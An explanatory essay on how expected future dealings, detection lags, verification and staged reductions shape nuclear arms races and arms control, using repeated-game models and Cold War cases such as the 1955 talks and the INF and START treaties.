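# The shadow of the future in nuclear arms races and arms control

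## How expected future dealings can restrain an arms race

In an arms race, rival states build weapons largely in response to each other's weapons. Arms control is the set of treaties and informal understandings through which they limit what they build. No authority above states can punish them for breaking a promise, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. One explanation of how restraint can survive under anarchy is the *shadow of the future*, the weight that expected later dealings have in a choice made now. A government that would gain by building extra missiles this year may hold back because it expects its rival to respond in later years and cares enough about those years.

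The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The political scientist Axelrod (1984) gave it its best-known form in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, and a year later a group of scholars applied it to wars, trade and arms races. The most important case here is the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, which produced enormous arsenals and a series of treaties limiting them.

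### Arming as a choice between four outcomes

Suppose two states each decide once a year whether to build a new weapon or hold back. Each state's result depends on both decisions, and game theorists label the four possible results with letters. The numbers below, which Axelrod used for illustration, show what one state gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R = 3 (joint restraint) | S = 0 (restraint alone) |
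| **State builds** | T = 5 (cheating alone) | P = 1 (joint arming) |

If both states rank these outcomes T > R > P > S, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would most like to be the only one with the new missile, but would rather neither had it than both. If they choose only once, each does better by building whatever the rival does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. So both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. The usual definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, so that the states cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

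A Stag Hunt has the ranking R > T > P > S. Two governments are in a Stag Hunt if each thinks a new missile is a waste of money when the rival has none, but indispensable when the rival builds one. Neither wants to cheat, but each will arm if it expects the other to, which is why some authors call this game a trust dilemma.

In a Deadlock, at least one side prefers joint arming to joint restraint (P > R). Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. It is then a mistake to say that cooperation failed, because joint restraint would not have benefited both sides. Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that an observer who sees conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the two sides missed a bargain.

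### How much the future must count

In the repeated game, the states meet again each year. Axelrod's discount parameter, *w*, is the value of the next round relative to this one. It lies between 0 and 1 and reflects both impatience and the chance that dealings end. A perfectly patient government that sees a 10 percent chance each year of the relationship ending has a *w* of 0.9. The parameter also falls when the other party looks unlikely to last. Axelrod gives the example of a manufacturer heading for bankruptcy, whose best customers suddenly find reasons not to pay.

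The harshest way to use the future is permanent retaliation: hold back until the rival builds once, then build forever. A state facing such a rival can compare two streams of payoffs. Steady restraint earns R every year, which adds up to R + wR + w²R + …, or R/(1−w). Cheating earns T once and P ever after, a total of T + wP/(1−w). Restraint is at least as good when

R/(1−w) ≥ T + wP/(1−w).

Multiplying both sides by 1−w and collecting terms gives

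w ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. The denominator is the drop from the cheater's payoff to the payoff of the arms race that follows. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1), or 1/2.

The same fraction shows how the three games differ. If an arms race becomes more bearable, so that P rises from 1 to 2, the threshold rises to 2/3, and it approaches 1 as P approaches R. In a Deadlock, where P is larger than R, the threshold is above 1 (as long as cheating alone is still the best outcome), so even a very patient state will not hold back. In a Stag Hunt, the top of the fraction is negative, so even a very impatient state will hold back if it trusts the other to do so.

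Tit-for-tat is milder than permanent retaliation. A state using it cooperates first, then copies the other side's last move. Because it resumes cooperation once its rival does, the rival can cheat in a way that permanent retaliation rules out. The rival can build one year, accept a year of lone restraint to restore good relations, then build again. Its payoffs alternate between T and S, and this pattern does no better than steady restraint only when *w* ≥ (T−R)/(R−S). Building every year must also do no better than steady restraint, which gives the same threshold as before. Tit-for-tat therefore holds when *w* is at least the larger of (T−R)/(T−P) and (T−R)/(R−S), the condition that Axelrod (2000) restates in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*. With the numbers in the table, these are 1/2 and 2/3, so *w* must be at least 2/3. At a *w* of 0.6, for instance, steady restraint is worth 7.5,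 alternate cheating about 7.8, and building every year only 6.5.

Permanent retaliation thus sustains cooperation at a lower *w* than tit-for-tat, and no conditional strategy can sustain it under worse conditions. It is still poor advice, because a single false alarm sets off an endless arms race. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod ran, while permanent retaliation finished 52nd of 62 entries in the larger one.

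A high *w* does not guarantee restraint. If the rival is certain to build every year, the best reply at any value of *w* is to build every year too. Axelrod proves that constant defection is always stable against a lone newcomer who tries another strategy, so two patient states can remain stuck in an arms race that both would prefer to leave.

### Known and unknown endings

The argument fails if both sides know which round is the last. In that round there is no future cooperation to protect, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma both build. Knowing this, neither has anything to gain from restraint in the round before, since the rival will build next time regardless. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both build from the start, however many rounds there are.

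This reasoning has to start from a known last round. When the end is uncertain, any round may be followed by another, and *w* already includes the chance that it will not be. Oye thinks the objection matters little in world politics because governments generally do not know when the last play will come. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, also gives it little weight, because the unravelling depends on fine details, such as both sides knowing the final date and each knowing that the other knows it. A treaty's expiry date is not by itself a last round, since the two states still have to deal with each other afterwards. But a leader's horizon can be shorter than the state's, and Oye expects politicians in their final term to discount the future more heavily than those who hope for another.

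### Which military decisions really repeat

Oye sets three conditions for treating a game as repeated. States must expect to keep dealing with each other, which they nearly always do, with the possible exception of global nuclear war. They must not discount the future so steeply that later rounds hardly matter. And the payoffs must stay fairly stable, so that play in one round does not change the game in the next. Oye considers this last condition quite restrictive.

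Yearly military budgets fit the model of a repeated game reasonably well. If one side spends more this year, the other can spend more next year, and both still have much the same options. A surprise attack does not fit the model when the attacker has the advantage. The victim may have little left to retaliate with, and a threat to respond in the next round carries little weight if the attack decides what that round will be. An arms race can include both kinds of decision. A modest increase in an arsenal is one move among many, but a weapon that makes a disarming first strike possible brings the rivals closer to a single, decisive choice. Oye suggests that the two sides may also find it easier to agree on a reduction if they make it in increments rather than all at once.

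Even when the game repeats, reciprocity depends on what the literature calls recognition and control. Recognition is the ability to tell whether the rival cooperated. It can fail because a violation stays hidden or because the two sides never agreed on what counts as one. Oye notes that Washington and Moscow held markedly different views of what breached the terms of détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s. Control is the ability to make one's own government respond as intended. Arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when doing so would reciprocate a rival's restraint, and a leader may find it easier to win domestic support for a fixed policy than for one that changes with the rival's behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) tests how much error of this kind tit-for-tat can tolerate.

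Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that the shadow of the future promotes cooperation when time horizons are long, stakes are regular, information about the other side's actions is reliable, and news of a change in those actions arrives quickly. Only the first condition concerns patience, so a government that cares greatly about the next twenty years may still have no reason to hold back if its rival would not notice the cheating.

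Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, used similar considerations to explain why states cooperate more readily over trade than over weapons, even though both take place under anarchy. A country that keeps its tariffs low while a partner cheats loses some sales, but a country that disarms alone may lose much more. Compliance with arms agreements is also harder to monitor, a point that opponents of the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) pressed. And when both sides grow more afraid of a pre-emptive strike, cooperation becomes harder just when they most need it.

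S, the payoff from restraint while the rival arms, does not appear in the condition for permanent retaliation, and a worse S lowers the second fraction in the tit-for-tat condition because it makes alternate cheating less rewarding. Both conditions assume that the rival already reciprocates. Until a state knows whether its rival will reciprocate, S can determine whether it shows restraint, which is why Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, counted small losses from being exploited among the conditions that favour cooperation.

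If *w* is 0.9 and the rival either plays tit-for-tat or always builds, the better strategy depends on how likely the rival is to reciprocate. Against a tit-for-tat rival, tit-for-tat earns 30 and constant building earns 14. Against a constant builder, tit-for-tat earns 9 and constant building earns 10. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better choice if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is above about 6 percent. If lone restraint is disastrous, with S at −20 and everything else unchanged, the required chance rises to about 57 percent.

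The distinction between trade and security is not absolute, however. In Oye's account, a currency devaluation under the old gold-exchange standard was much like a surprise attack because it could suddenly cut the value of another country's reserves, while a military budget is like an ordinary move in a repeated game. The important difference is how much one country can take from another by cheating once before the other can respond.

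### Why a long horizon can delay agreement

Rivals have to choose among many possible forms of joint restraint, not just the single, known arrangement assumed so far. They can freeze arsenals at present levels or at equal ones, and they can count bombers or leave them out, and each version suits one side better. Fearon argues that states therefore have to bargain first over which deal to adopt and then enforce it. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma describes the enforcement problem but is a poor model of the bargaining.

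In Fearon's model, two states know of two acceptable deals but disagree about which is better. Each can concede or hold out, and while both hold out, neither gets the benefits of a deal. Once one concedes, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cheating brings permanent retaliation. A long horizon makes the deal easier to enforce. But it also leads both sides to hold out longer, because each state's preferred deal becomes more valuable when its advantage lasts longer, and conceding today is little better than conceding tomorrow.

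Write x and y for what a state gets each year from its preferred deal and from the other one, c₁ and c₂ for the two states' yearly costs of having no deal, and r for the rate at which they discount the future. A low r means a long shadow, like a high *w*. If the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(x−y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x−y)]).

As the discount rate r falls towards zero, the delay before a deal grows without limit. In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 1 a year, the worse deal is worth 0, and each side loses 5 a year without a deal. The average wait is one year at a discount rate of 10 percent and, by the same formula, two years at 5 percent.

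Fearon applies this to the early Cold War. Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials in the 1950s were in a Deadlock, meaning that they preferred an unconstrained race to any agreement they could get. Fearon reads the same years as a costly standoff. In a memo of June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He added that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power, "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". On this reading, Dulles saw the race as expensive but thought the eventual terms were worth waiting for.

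The memo fits Fearon's account well, but it is weak evidence that patience caused the delay. Dulles expected the other side to tire first, and that belief about relative strength could have produced the same policy at many discount rates. Fearon concedes that discount rates are very hard to measure and offers only broad comparisons. The model is also restrictive because it allows only two deals. Standard theory predicts immediate agreement when bargainers can split the difference and know each other's costs, although long standoffs are again possible if they don't know those costs.

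It is hard to tell from the record of negotiations whether disagreement over terms or fear of cheating is the greater obstacle to arms control. States have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect that any deal would fail because it could not be enforced. Historians who study serious talks will therefore find governments arguing much more about terms than about cheating, even if fear of cheating kept most talks from starting.

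Still, the objection means that lengthening the horizon may not always help. A longer horizon clearly helps when neither side can yet trust the other to keep any bargain, but when enforcement is already good enough, lengthening it further may mostly increase what each side loses by conceding. Fearon's model also implies that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. By that logic, rivals should find a five-year freeze easier to agree on than a permanent one, though each side would also have less to lose by breaking the shorter freeze.

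## When arms races can be slowed: Downs, Rocke and Siverson's analysis

In most of the repeated games described so far, both governments prefer joint restraint to an arms race, and each can see what the other builds. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) asked how a state can slow a race when these conditions may not hold. They compared acting alone, bargaining tacitly through actions, and negotiating. Which strategies can work depends on what each side wants and how badly it misjudges the other.

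Their examples come from 19th- and 20th-century arms races that did not end in war. Most are on a 1958 list by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He counted thirteen races in those two centuries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987 reprint). Eight had not led to war, from the rivalry between Britain and France in 1840–1866 to the one between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1946.

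Whether an arms race "did not end in war" depends on the date chosen for its end. Huntington ends the Anglo-German race in 1912, two years before the two countries fought, and the race between Japan and the United States in 1922, nineteen years before Pearl Harbor. The list also leaves out the races that did end in war. The cases can therefore illustrate how restraint comes about, but they can't show whether it kept the peace.

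### Which preferences can produce a race

Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, a follow-up to the earlier paper, point out that the only preference an arms race requires of each side is for joint arming over restraint alone (P > S). That holds in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and a Deadlock, so we can infer little about what either state wants from the fact that they are racing. They may even want different things. Downs and colleagues therefore analyse one state's preferences at a time and combine the two sides afterwards.

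The condition excludes Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. Its ranking is T > R > S > P, so joint arming is the worst result, and a state that expects its rival to build would rather hold back. Both states might build for a year, but neither would want to continue. Downs and colleagues reject Chicken as too unstable to represent a race in which both sides keep building.

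The exclusion is open to question. Oye observes that in repeated Chicken a driver may refuse to swerve now to make the other swerve later, and two states that both reason this way could keep building for some time. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some of the games they exclude can lead to arms races when information is imperfect. For example, a government with Chicken preferences would build if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to give in.

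### Acting alone

A rival with Stag Hunt preferences arms out of fear, so a state may slow the race just by making itself less threatening. A rival in a Prisoner's Dilemma would take advantage of that restraint, so a state acting alone has to change the payoffs. Oye gives the example of a superpower that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, which reduces both its own gains from a surprise attack and its adversary's fear of one.

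Downs and colleagues cite the fortresses in Belgium that had faced France. After the London Conference of the early 1830s, at which the great powers settled Belgium's status, the British foreign minister, Palmerston, wrote that these fortresses would disappear as points of attack on French territory. He thought France should see this as "the most signal and unequivocal proofs of the pacific spirit" of the other powers. A state cannot quickly get back a fortress it has given up, so the gesture was stronger evidence of peaceful intent than a promise. But Palmerston spoke for one of the powers making the gesture, and his opinion of what France should conclude is poor evidence of what it did conclude. Several powers also acted together through a protocol, so this is only partly an example of unilateral action.

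Defensive weapons may not slow a race either. Downs and colleagues imagine a defence that makes each enemy weapon 10 percent less effective. The enemy now needs about 10 percent more weapons for any given objective, so each unit of military effect costs about 10 percent more. The enemy's response depends on its price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount it buys for each 1 percent rise in price. With an elasticity of −1, it buys 10 percent less military effect but needs 10 percent more weapons per unit, so the number of weapons hardly changes. With an elasticity of −0.5, it gives up only 5 percent of the effect and builds 4 or 5 percent more weapons. With −1.5, it builds about 6 percent fewer. A government that regards its targets as indispensable will therefore respond to a defence by building more weapons.

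### Bargaining through actions

Tacit bargaining means trying to change a rival's policy through one's own actions instead of through talks. It differs from acting alone because the state will withdraw its restraint if the rival does not respond. Downs and Rocke quote a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would temporarily put half its strategic forces out of use by sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothballing half its bombers. The Soviet Union would have six weeks to do likewise. If it did, the arrangement would become permanent.

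Garwin's plan was designed for a Prisoner's Dilemma. The cut is large enough for the other side to notice, the deadline limits how long the United States would hold back alone, and the United States could dig out its silos if Moscow did not reciprocate. The plan would be pointless against a Deadlock rival, who would keep building no matter what the United States did.

An episode from 1956 shows how uncertain the response to such a move can be. In May, the Soviet Union announced a second series of reductions in its armed forces. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, cites the background statement for the press that President Eisenhower's disarmament committee prepared in response. The Soviet cuts could have been an invitation to reciprocate, but a government can also cut troops to save money or because it is relying more on nuclear weapons.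 American officials had to judge the reason for the cuts before deciding whether there was anything to reciprocate.

### Negotiating

Talks can settle details that countries cannot convey through actions alone. According to *Arms Control and Arms Race*, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to cut their battleship fleets according to fixed ratios, build no new battleships for ten years, and limit the tonnage and armament of each ship. It is hard to see how they could have communicated these ratios by scrapping ships and waiting for one another to respond.

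The number of parties was another reason to negotiate. Oye explains that reciprocity works best between two states, because retaliation then affects only the state that cheated. If Britain had exceeded its share and the United States had responded by building more ships, those ships would have threatened Japan as well, and Japan might have built more in turn. An agreed ratio at least makes clear which state broke it first.

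Huntington's dates suggest a partial success. He lists the race between Japan and the United States as ending in 1922, but the one between Britain and the United States as continuing until 1930. Talks could not have achieved even this partial success if any of the three countries had been in a Deadlock.

### What errors do to tit-for-tat

Downs and colleagues describe four kinds of uncertainty that complicate all these strategies. A rival may deliberately misrepresent its strength or aims. Intelligence services may miss what the rival is building. A government may misinterpret accurate information. Leaders may not fully control what their own side does.

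Statements meant for a domestic audience can also mislead a rival. Evangelista notes that Soviet supporters of arms talks often had to tell critics at home that the country was strong enough to negotiate. Some Western analysts accepted these claims and assumed that the Soviets felt confident, even though the nuclear balance then heavily favoured the United States and its allies.

Misinterpretation plays a part in a well-known account of the years before 1914 by Edward Grey, then British foreign secretary. As *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) retells it, each side saw the other's arms purchases as hostile, which intensified the race and helped produce the opposing alliances. Grey had a personal interest in this explanation because it spreads the blame widely, but misinterpretation could intensify a race even if every government knew exactly how many ships the others had.

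Downs and colleagues ran a simple simulation to see how sensitive tit-for-tat is to imperfect recognition and control. A short calculation shows why even rare errors matter. If two states both play tit-for-tat and each has a 5 percent chance every year of misreading the other's last move, the first error comes after about ten years on average. One state then builds in response to a buildup that never happened, the other retaliates, and they take turns building until another error either restores mutual restraint or sets both building at once. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. With the payoffs used earlier, each state averages 2.25 a year, compared with 3 under unbroken restraint. Better intelligence delays the first breakdown but does not change this long-run average unless it eliminates errors.

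Faster reactions have a mixed effect. Downs and colleagues argue that if a state can respond within a week, an analyst should treat each week as a round of the game. A *w* of 0.9 a year corresponds to about 0.998 a week, so a state has much less time to gain enough from cheating to make it worthwhile. But judging a rival every week also gives a state 52 chances a year to misjudge it.

The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose the two states sometimes mistake restraint for building but never the reverse. Once both are building, each sees this correctly and copies it, so the race never stops. If they only mistake building for restraint, they eventually return to joint restraint and stay there. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found a similar contrast in computer simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Errors in the cooperative direction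 helped forgiving strategies escape endless retaliation but also left them open to exploitation.

More forgiving strategies can limit the damage. The strategy that gives *Don't Look Back in Anger* its title normally retaliates after being exploited, but it stops after two rounds of mutual punishment, or when its own loss follows a round in which it gained at the other's expense. Suppose both states use this strategy and one wrongly thinks the other has built weapons. It builds in reply, and the other, which sees this as unprovoked, builds the year after. The first state has now gained once and then lost once, so it does not retaliate, and both return to restraint without having to agree on who started it. Under tit-for-tat, the same mistake would have kept them retaliating in turn.

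### When a gesture pays

In the 1987 paper, Downs and Rocke replaced the yes-or-no choice with a choice of how much to build. In their simulation, the cost of expanding an arsenal includes a term that grows with the square of the increase, because industry and the political system struggle to handle very large increases. Each state therefore has a best yearly increase, which is the same whatever its rival does, and the simulation starts with both states already building at that rate.

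State A then considers a cooperative gesture, either a smaller increase than usual or a cut. It does not know which of three possible rivals it faces. If both states have been adding 10 units a year and A drops to 6, each rival would respond as follows.

| Rival's strategy | Rule | Rival's next increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Copy A's last change | 6 |
| Cautious reciprocity | Answer a gesture with a smaller one | 8 |
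| Deadlock | Repeat its own last increase | 10 |

The rules are Downs and Rocke's, but the 10 and the 6 are illustrative. The cautious rival chooses the midpoint between A's last move and its own. If A stays at 6, this rival moves to 8, then 7, then 6.5, so A must stay more restrained than its rival for several years to get most of the benefit. After one year, A may not be able to tell a cautious rival from a Deadlock rival whose build-up has slowed for some other reason.

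Downs and Rocke measured the value of a gesture as the percentage change in A's payoff compared with making no gesture. They then compared seven strategies for A, weighting each strategy's result against each type of rival by the chance that A faced that type. No strategy is best against all three types.

Their base case sets the parameter for the benefit of arms at 6, and a low-benefit case halves it to 3. When arms bring less benefit, a state loses less by building fewer of them, so an unanswered gesture does less harm. But the rival's restraint is presumably also worth less to A, so a lower benefit doesn't necessarily make a gesture more attractive.

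The starting point also affects how large a gesture should be. Near the best rate of building, a state loses very little from a small cut. The loss grows roughly with the square of the cut, so the loss from cutting 4 units is about sixteen times the loss from cutting 1. This favours small steps, but a suspicious rival is likely to overlook them. Downs and Rocke also studied what happens when perception is biased.

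Suppose each side overestimates the other's increase by 1 unit and copies what it thinks it sees. A drops from 10 to 6. Its rival sees 7 and builds 7, A sees 8 and builds 8, and after two more moves they are back at 10. Both tried to reciprocate, but each thought the other was building a little more than it should. Downs and Rocke give no precise historical basis for the bias in their simulation. They chose its size because a larger one made tacit bargaining almost impossible and a smaller one would have been "historically naive". If real governments are more suspicious than this, the simulation makes tacit bargaining look too easy.

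The analysis may also be too favorable to bargaining. Both states begin at their best rate of building arms, so a failed attempt at bargaining cannot make the race much worse. Downs and Rocke say that starting from a lower rate would have strengthened their conclusions.

### When technology changes the payoffs

These simulations keep the value of weapons fixed, but technological innovation can change it during a race. Stephen Majeski's 1986 model of arms races lets such innovation alter the payoffs.

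In the earlier example, if a new weapon raises the payoff from cheating alone (T) from 5 to 7, the *w* needed for permanent retaliation to sustain restraint rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Tit-for-tat can no longer sustain restraint at any *w*, because a state that alternates between cheating and accepting punishment now averages 3.5 a year, more than the 3 it gets from steady restraint. If an innovation that favours defence instead lowers T to 4, a *w* of only 1/3 is enough for either strategy.

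Expected innovation can also weaken restraint before it arrives. If both states know that a weapon due in five years will make them build regardless of how either has behaved, its arrival has the same effect as a known last round. Governments can rarely predict so precisely when a breakthrough will come, but a state that expects one soon has less reason to preserve an arrangement based on today's weapons.

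### The disarmament talks of May 1955

By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. The Soviet Union presented a new proposal on 10 May, but the negotiations failed. The episode looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma in which distrust prevented a deal that both sides wanted.

Declassified American documents led Evangelista to a different conclusion. They included records of National Security Council meetings in May and June 1955 and memoranda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson. The Reagan administration had refused in 1982 to release much of Wilson's memorandum, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989. The documents indicate that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so the game was Deadlock and better Soviet reciprocity could not have saved the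 treaty.

Evangelista uses the case to criticize two theories of cooperation. Tit-for-tat treats a state as a single actor and so ignores domestic pressures to arm. In GRIT, proposed by the psychologist Charles Osgood, a state makes a series of conciliatory moves to reduce its rival's distrust. GRIT assumes that the obstacle is how leaders perceive the enemy, but reassurance does little if leaders have other reasons not to want the agreement.

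Defenders of the approach can reply that this is what it predicts. Downs and colleagues call the preference structure the key to their analysis. They examine each side separately, so they can allow for an American Deadlock alongside a Soviet wish for restraint. Oye also says that they investigate the domestic sources of preferences, so Evangelista's complaint applies more to tit-for-tat as a general strategy than to the 1985 paper.

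That reply is sound only if analysts can establish preferences without looking at the outcome. If every failed negotiation counts as a Deadlock because it failed, no case can count against the theory. Evangelista avoids this problem by using what officials wrote during the talks. But this evidence took more than thirty years to become public, and the Soviet negotiators of 1955 had to choose a strategy without it.

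The documents also make it harder to speak of a single American preference. Evangelista contrasts Dulles's views with those of the Defense Department, and on Fearon's reading Dulles was holding out for better terms. An official who wants a better treaty and one who wants no treaty will both reject today's offer, but only the first would respond to a better one. Evangelista therefore stresses the link between coalitions inside a government and its bargaining with other states. On that view, a Soviet concession that could not persuade the US government as a whole might still have helped the Americans who wanted an agreement argue against those who did not.

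## How verification, staged treaties and repeated summits changed the incentives

In December 1987, thirty-two years after the disarmament talks of 1955 failed, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles and let each country inspect the other's bases. By then, satellites had made some kinds of cheating easy to see, negotiators were pursuing narrower treaties instead of general disarmament, and the two leaders were meeting about once a year. The effect of better monitoring is the easiest of these to calculate.

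### What slow or unreliable detection costs

Retaliation can begin only when the other side knows about the cheating and is ready to respond. The detection lag, k, is the number of years for which cheating goes unanswered. The cheat earns T in each of those years and P in every later year, so under permanent retaliation restraint is at least as good when

R/(1−w) ≥ T(1−wᵏ)/(1−w) + wᵏP/(1−w),

which simplifies to

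wᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 1/2. The required *w* is 0.50 if the rival responds after one year, 0.71 after two, 0.84 after four and 0.93 after ten.

Part of the lag is political. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If satellites spot a banned missile within a year but the government takes three more years to act, k is 4.

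Detection may also be a matter of luck. Suppose the rival has a probability q of catching each year's cheating. A year of cheating gains T−R. If the rival catches it, the cheat loses R−P in every later year, a loss worth w(R−P)/(1−w) today. Cheating therefore does not pay when

q ≥ (T−R)(1−w) / [(R−P)w].

With the usual payoffs, deterring a cheat requires an annual detection chance, q, of at least (1−w)/w, which is 0.25 when *w* is 0.8. At that rate, a monitor takes four years on average to catch a persistent cheat. If detection always took exactly four years, *w* would have to be at least 0.84, because a cheat who knew the lag could count on going undetected until then.

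The required detection probability rises with T, the value of cheating alone. At a *w* of 0.9, it is 0.11 when T is 5 and 0.94 when T is 20. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the agency aims for a similarly high detection probability, 90 to 95 percent, for the most sensitive material. It typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to discover a diversion before the state can finish a bomb.

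### From satellites to inspectors

The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped the superpowers' offensive missiles and, through the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, their missile defences. Verification relied only on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. Moscow had refused inspections for fear of espionage. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded when talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. Missile silos do not move, so each side could count the other's from space.

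Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it covered were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night. So the treaty added on-site inspections, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended them to long-range weapons. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other side's inspectors visited a limited number of times a year to count and measure them. Inspectors went only to declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find any hidden sites. START also banned practices that would interfere with the other side's monitoring, such as encrypting data from missile tests, though it allowed 11 exceptions a year.

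Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of INF, START or New START, the 2010 successor treaty. Few observers think either side tried to keep strategic forces far above the limits. This may mean the prospect of detection deterred cheating, but it also means nobody has tested these systems against the most serious kind.

The only accusation of serious, secret cheating under these three treaties came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States said Russia had developed and tested a banned missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, although the timing of the accusation leaves some doubt about how quickly the monitoring worked.

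Inspectors missed much more under the IAEA's original safeguards, which concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities without the agency noticing. None of them obtained a weapon, and after Iraq came close in the early 1990s, governments gave the agency wider powers to investigate undeclared sites. Under the original system, the probability of detection, q, was high at declared sites and very low everywhere else, so a government that wanted to cheat had an incentive to do it at undeclared sites.

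### When inspection is itself a threat

States seldom welcome inspectors, even though a higher *q* lets restraint survive at a lower *w*. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The inspected state must therefore reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that its rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Their model implies that without this danger, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, even if cheating were very tempting.

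The risk that inspections would expose military weaknesses helps explain why the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could hardly miss a battleship under construction, but limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low some of its stocks of war material had fallen.

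It was harder to tell whether Iraq was cheating in the 1990s. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

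The same problem held up the INF talks. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would expose stealth technology and industrial secrets. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, they asked for intrusive inspections but for access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this arrangement, but American officials thought it could not hide enough to make cheating worthwhile.

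### Splitting a reduction into steps

Putting less at stake in each move also reduces the temptation to cheat. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the chance of later agreements. Two parties with no later business can create some by dividing the present bargain into parts. Two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross, provided the other pays too, may both be tempted to cheat. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment.

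Axelrod argued for carrying out arms treaties in many small steps. Each side can then respond to an inadequate reduction at the next stage, provided it can tell what the other side did at the previous one.

Suppose that cheating on a whole reduction gains a state 10, while completing it honestly is worth 6. If the reduction happens in one step, both sides cheat and it fails. Suppose instead that it happens in six equal steps, each worth 1 if both sides comply, with no discounting between them. Cheating at the first step gains about 1.7 and forfeits 6, and cheating at the fifth still forfeits 2. But cheating at the last step forfeits only 1, so both sides cheat there. Expecting this, they also cheat at the fifth step, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

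The deal can survive if completing it brings lasting benefits that cheating would destroy. These benefits must be worth at least 4 for an undivided deal and 0.7 (the difference between 1.7 and 1) for a deal with six steps. With sixty steps, less than 0.1 is enough. Splitting a reduction shrinks the last-round problem without removing it, so even a modest later relationship can solve it. Schelling accordingly advised adversaries who hoped for a large settlement to keep minor issues open for negotiation.

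It is optimistic to assume that disarmament can proceed in equal steps. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. If two states are reducing their arsenals to zero, the temptation to cheat may be greatest at the last step.

The four main sets of limits between Washington and Moscow used steps in different ways.

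| Agreement | Limits | Verification | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT I (1972)** | Caps on offensive missiles and missile defences | National technical means | Offensive caps for five years, no reductions |
| **INF (1987)** | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | National technical means, declarations, inspections, monitors at factory gates | Elimination within three years |
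| **START (1991)** | Fewer long-range weapons | As for INF, with more types of inspection | Three phases over seven years |
| **New START (2010)** | Further limits on long-range weapons | Fewer types of inspection, direct warhead counts, no factory monitors | One deadline after seven years |

START comes closest to the worked example. The INF Treaty eliminated only one class of missile. Both sides kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hidden intermediate-range missiles would have changed little.

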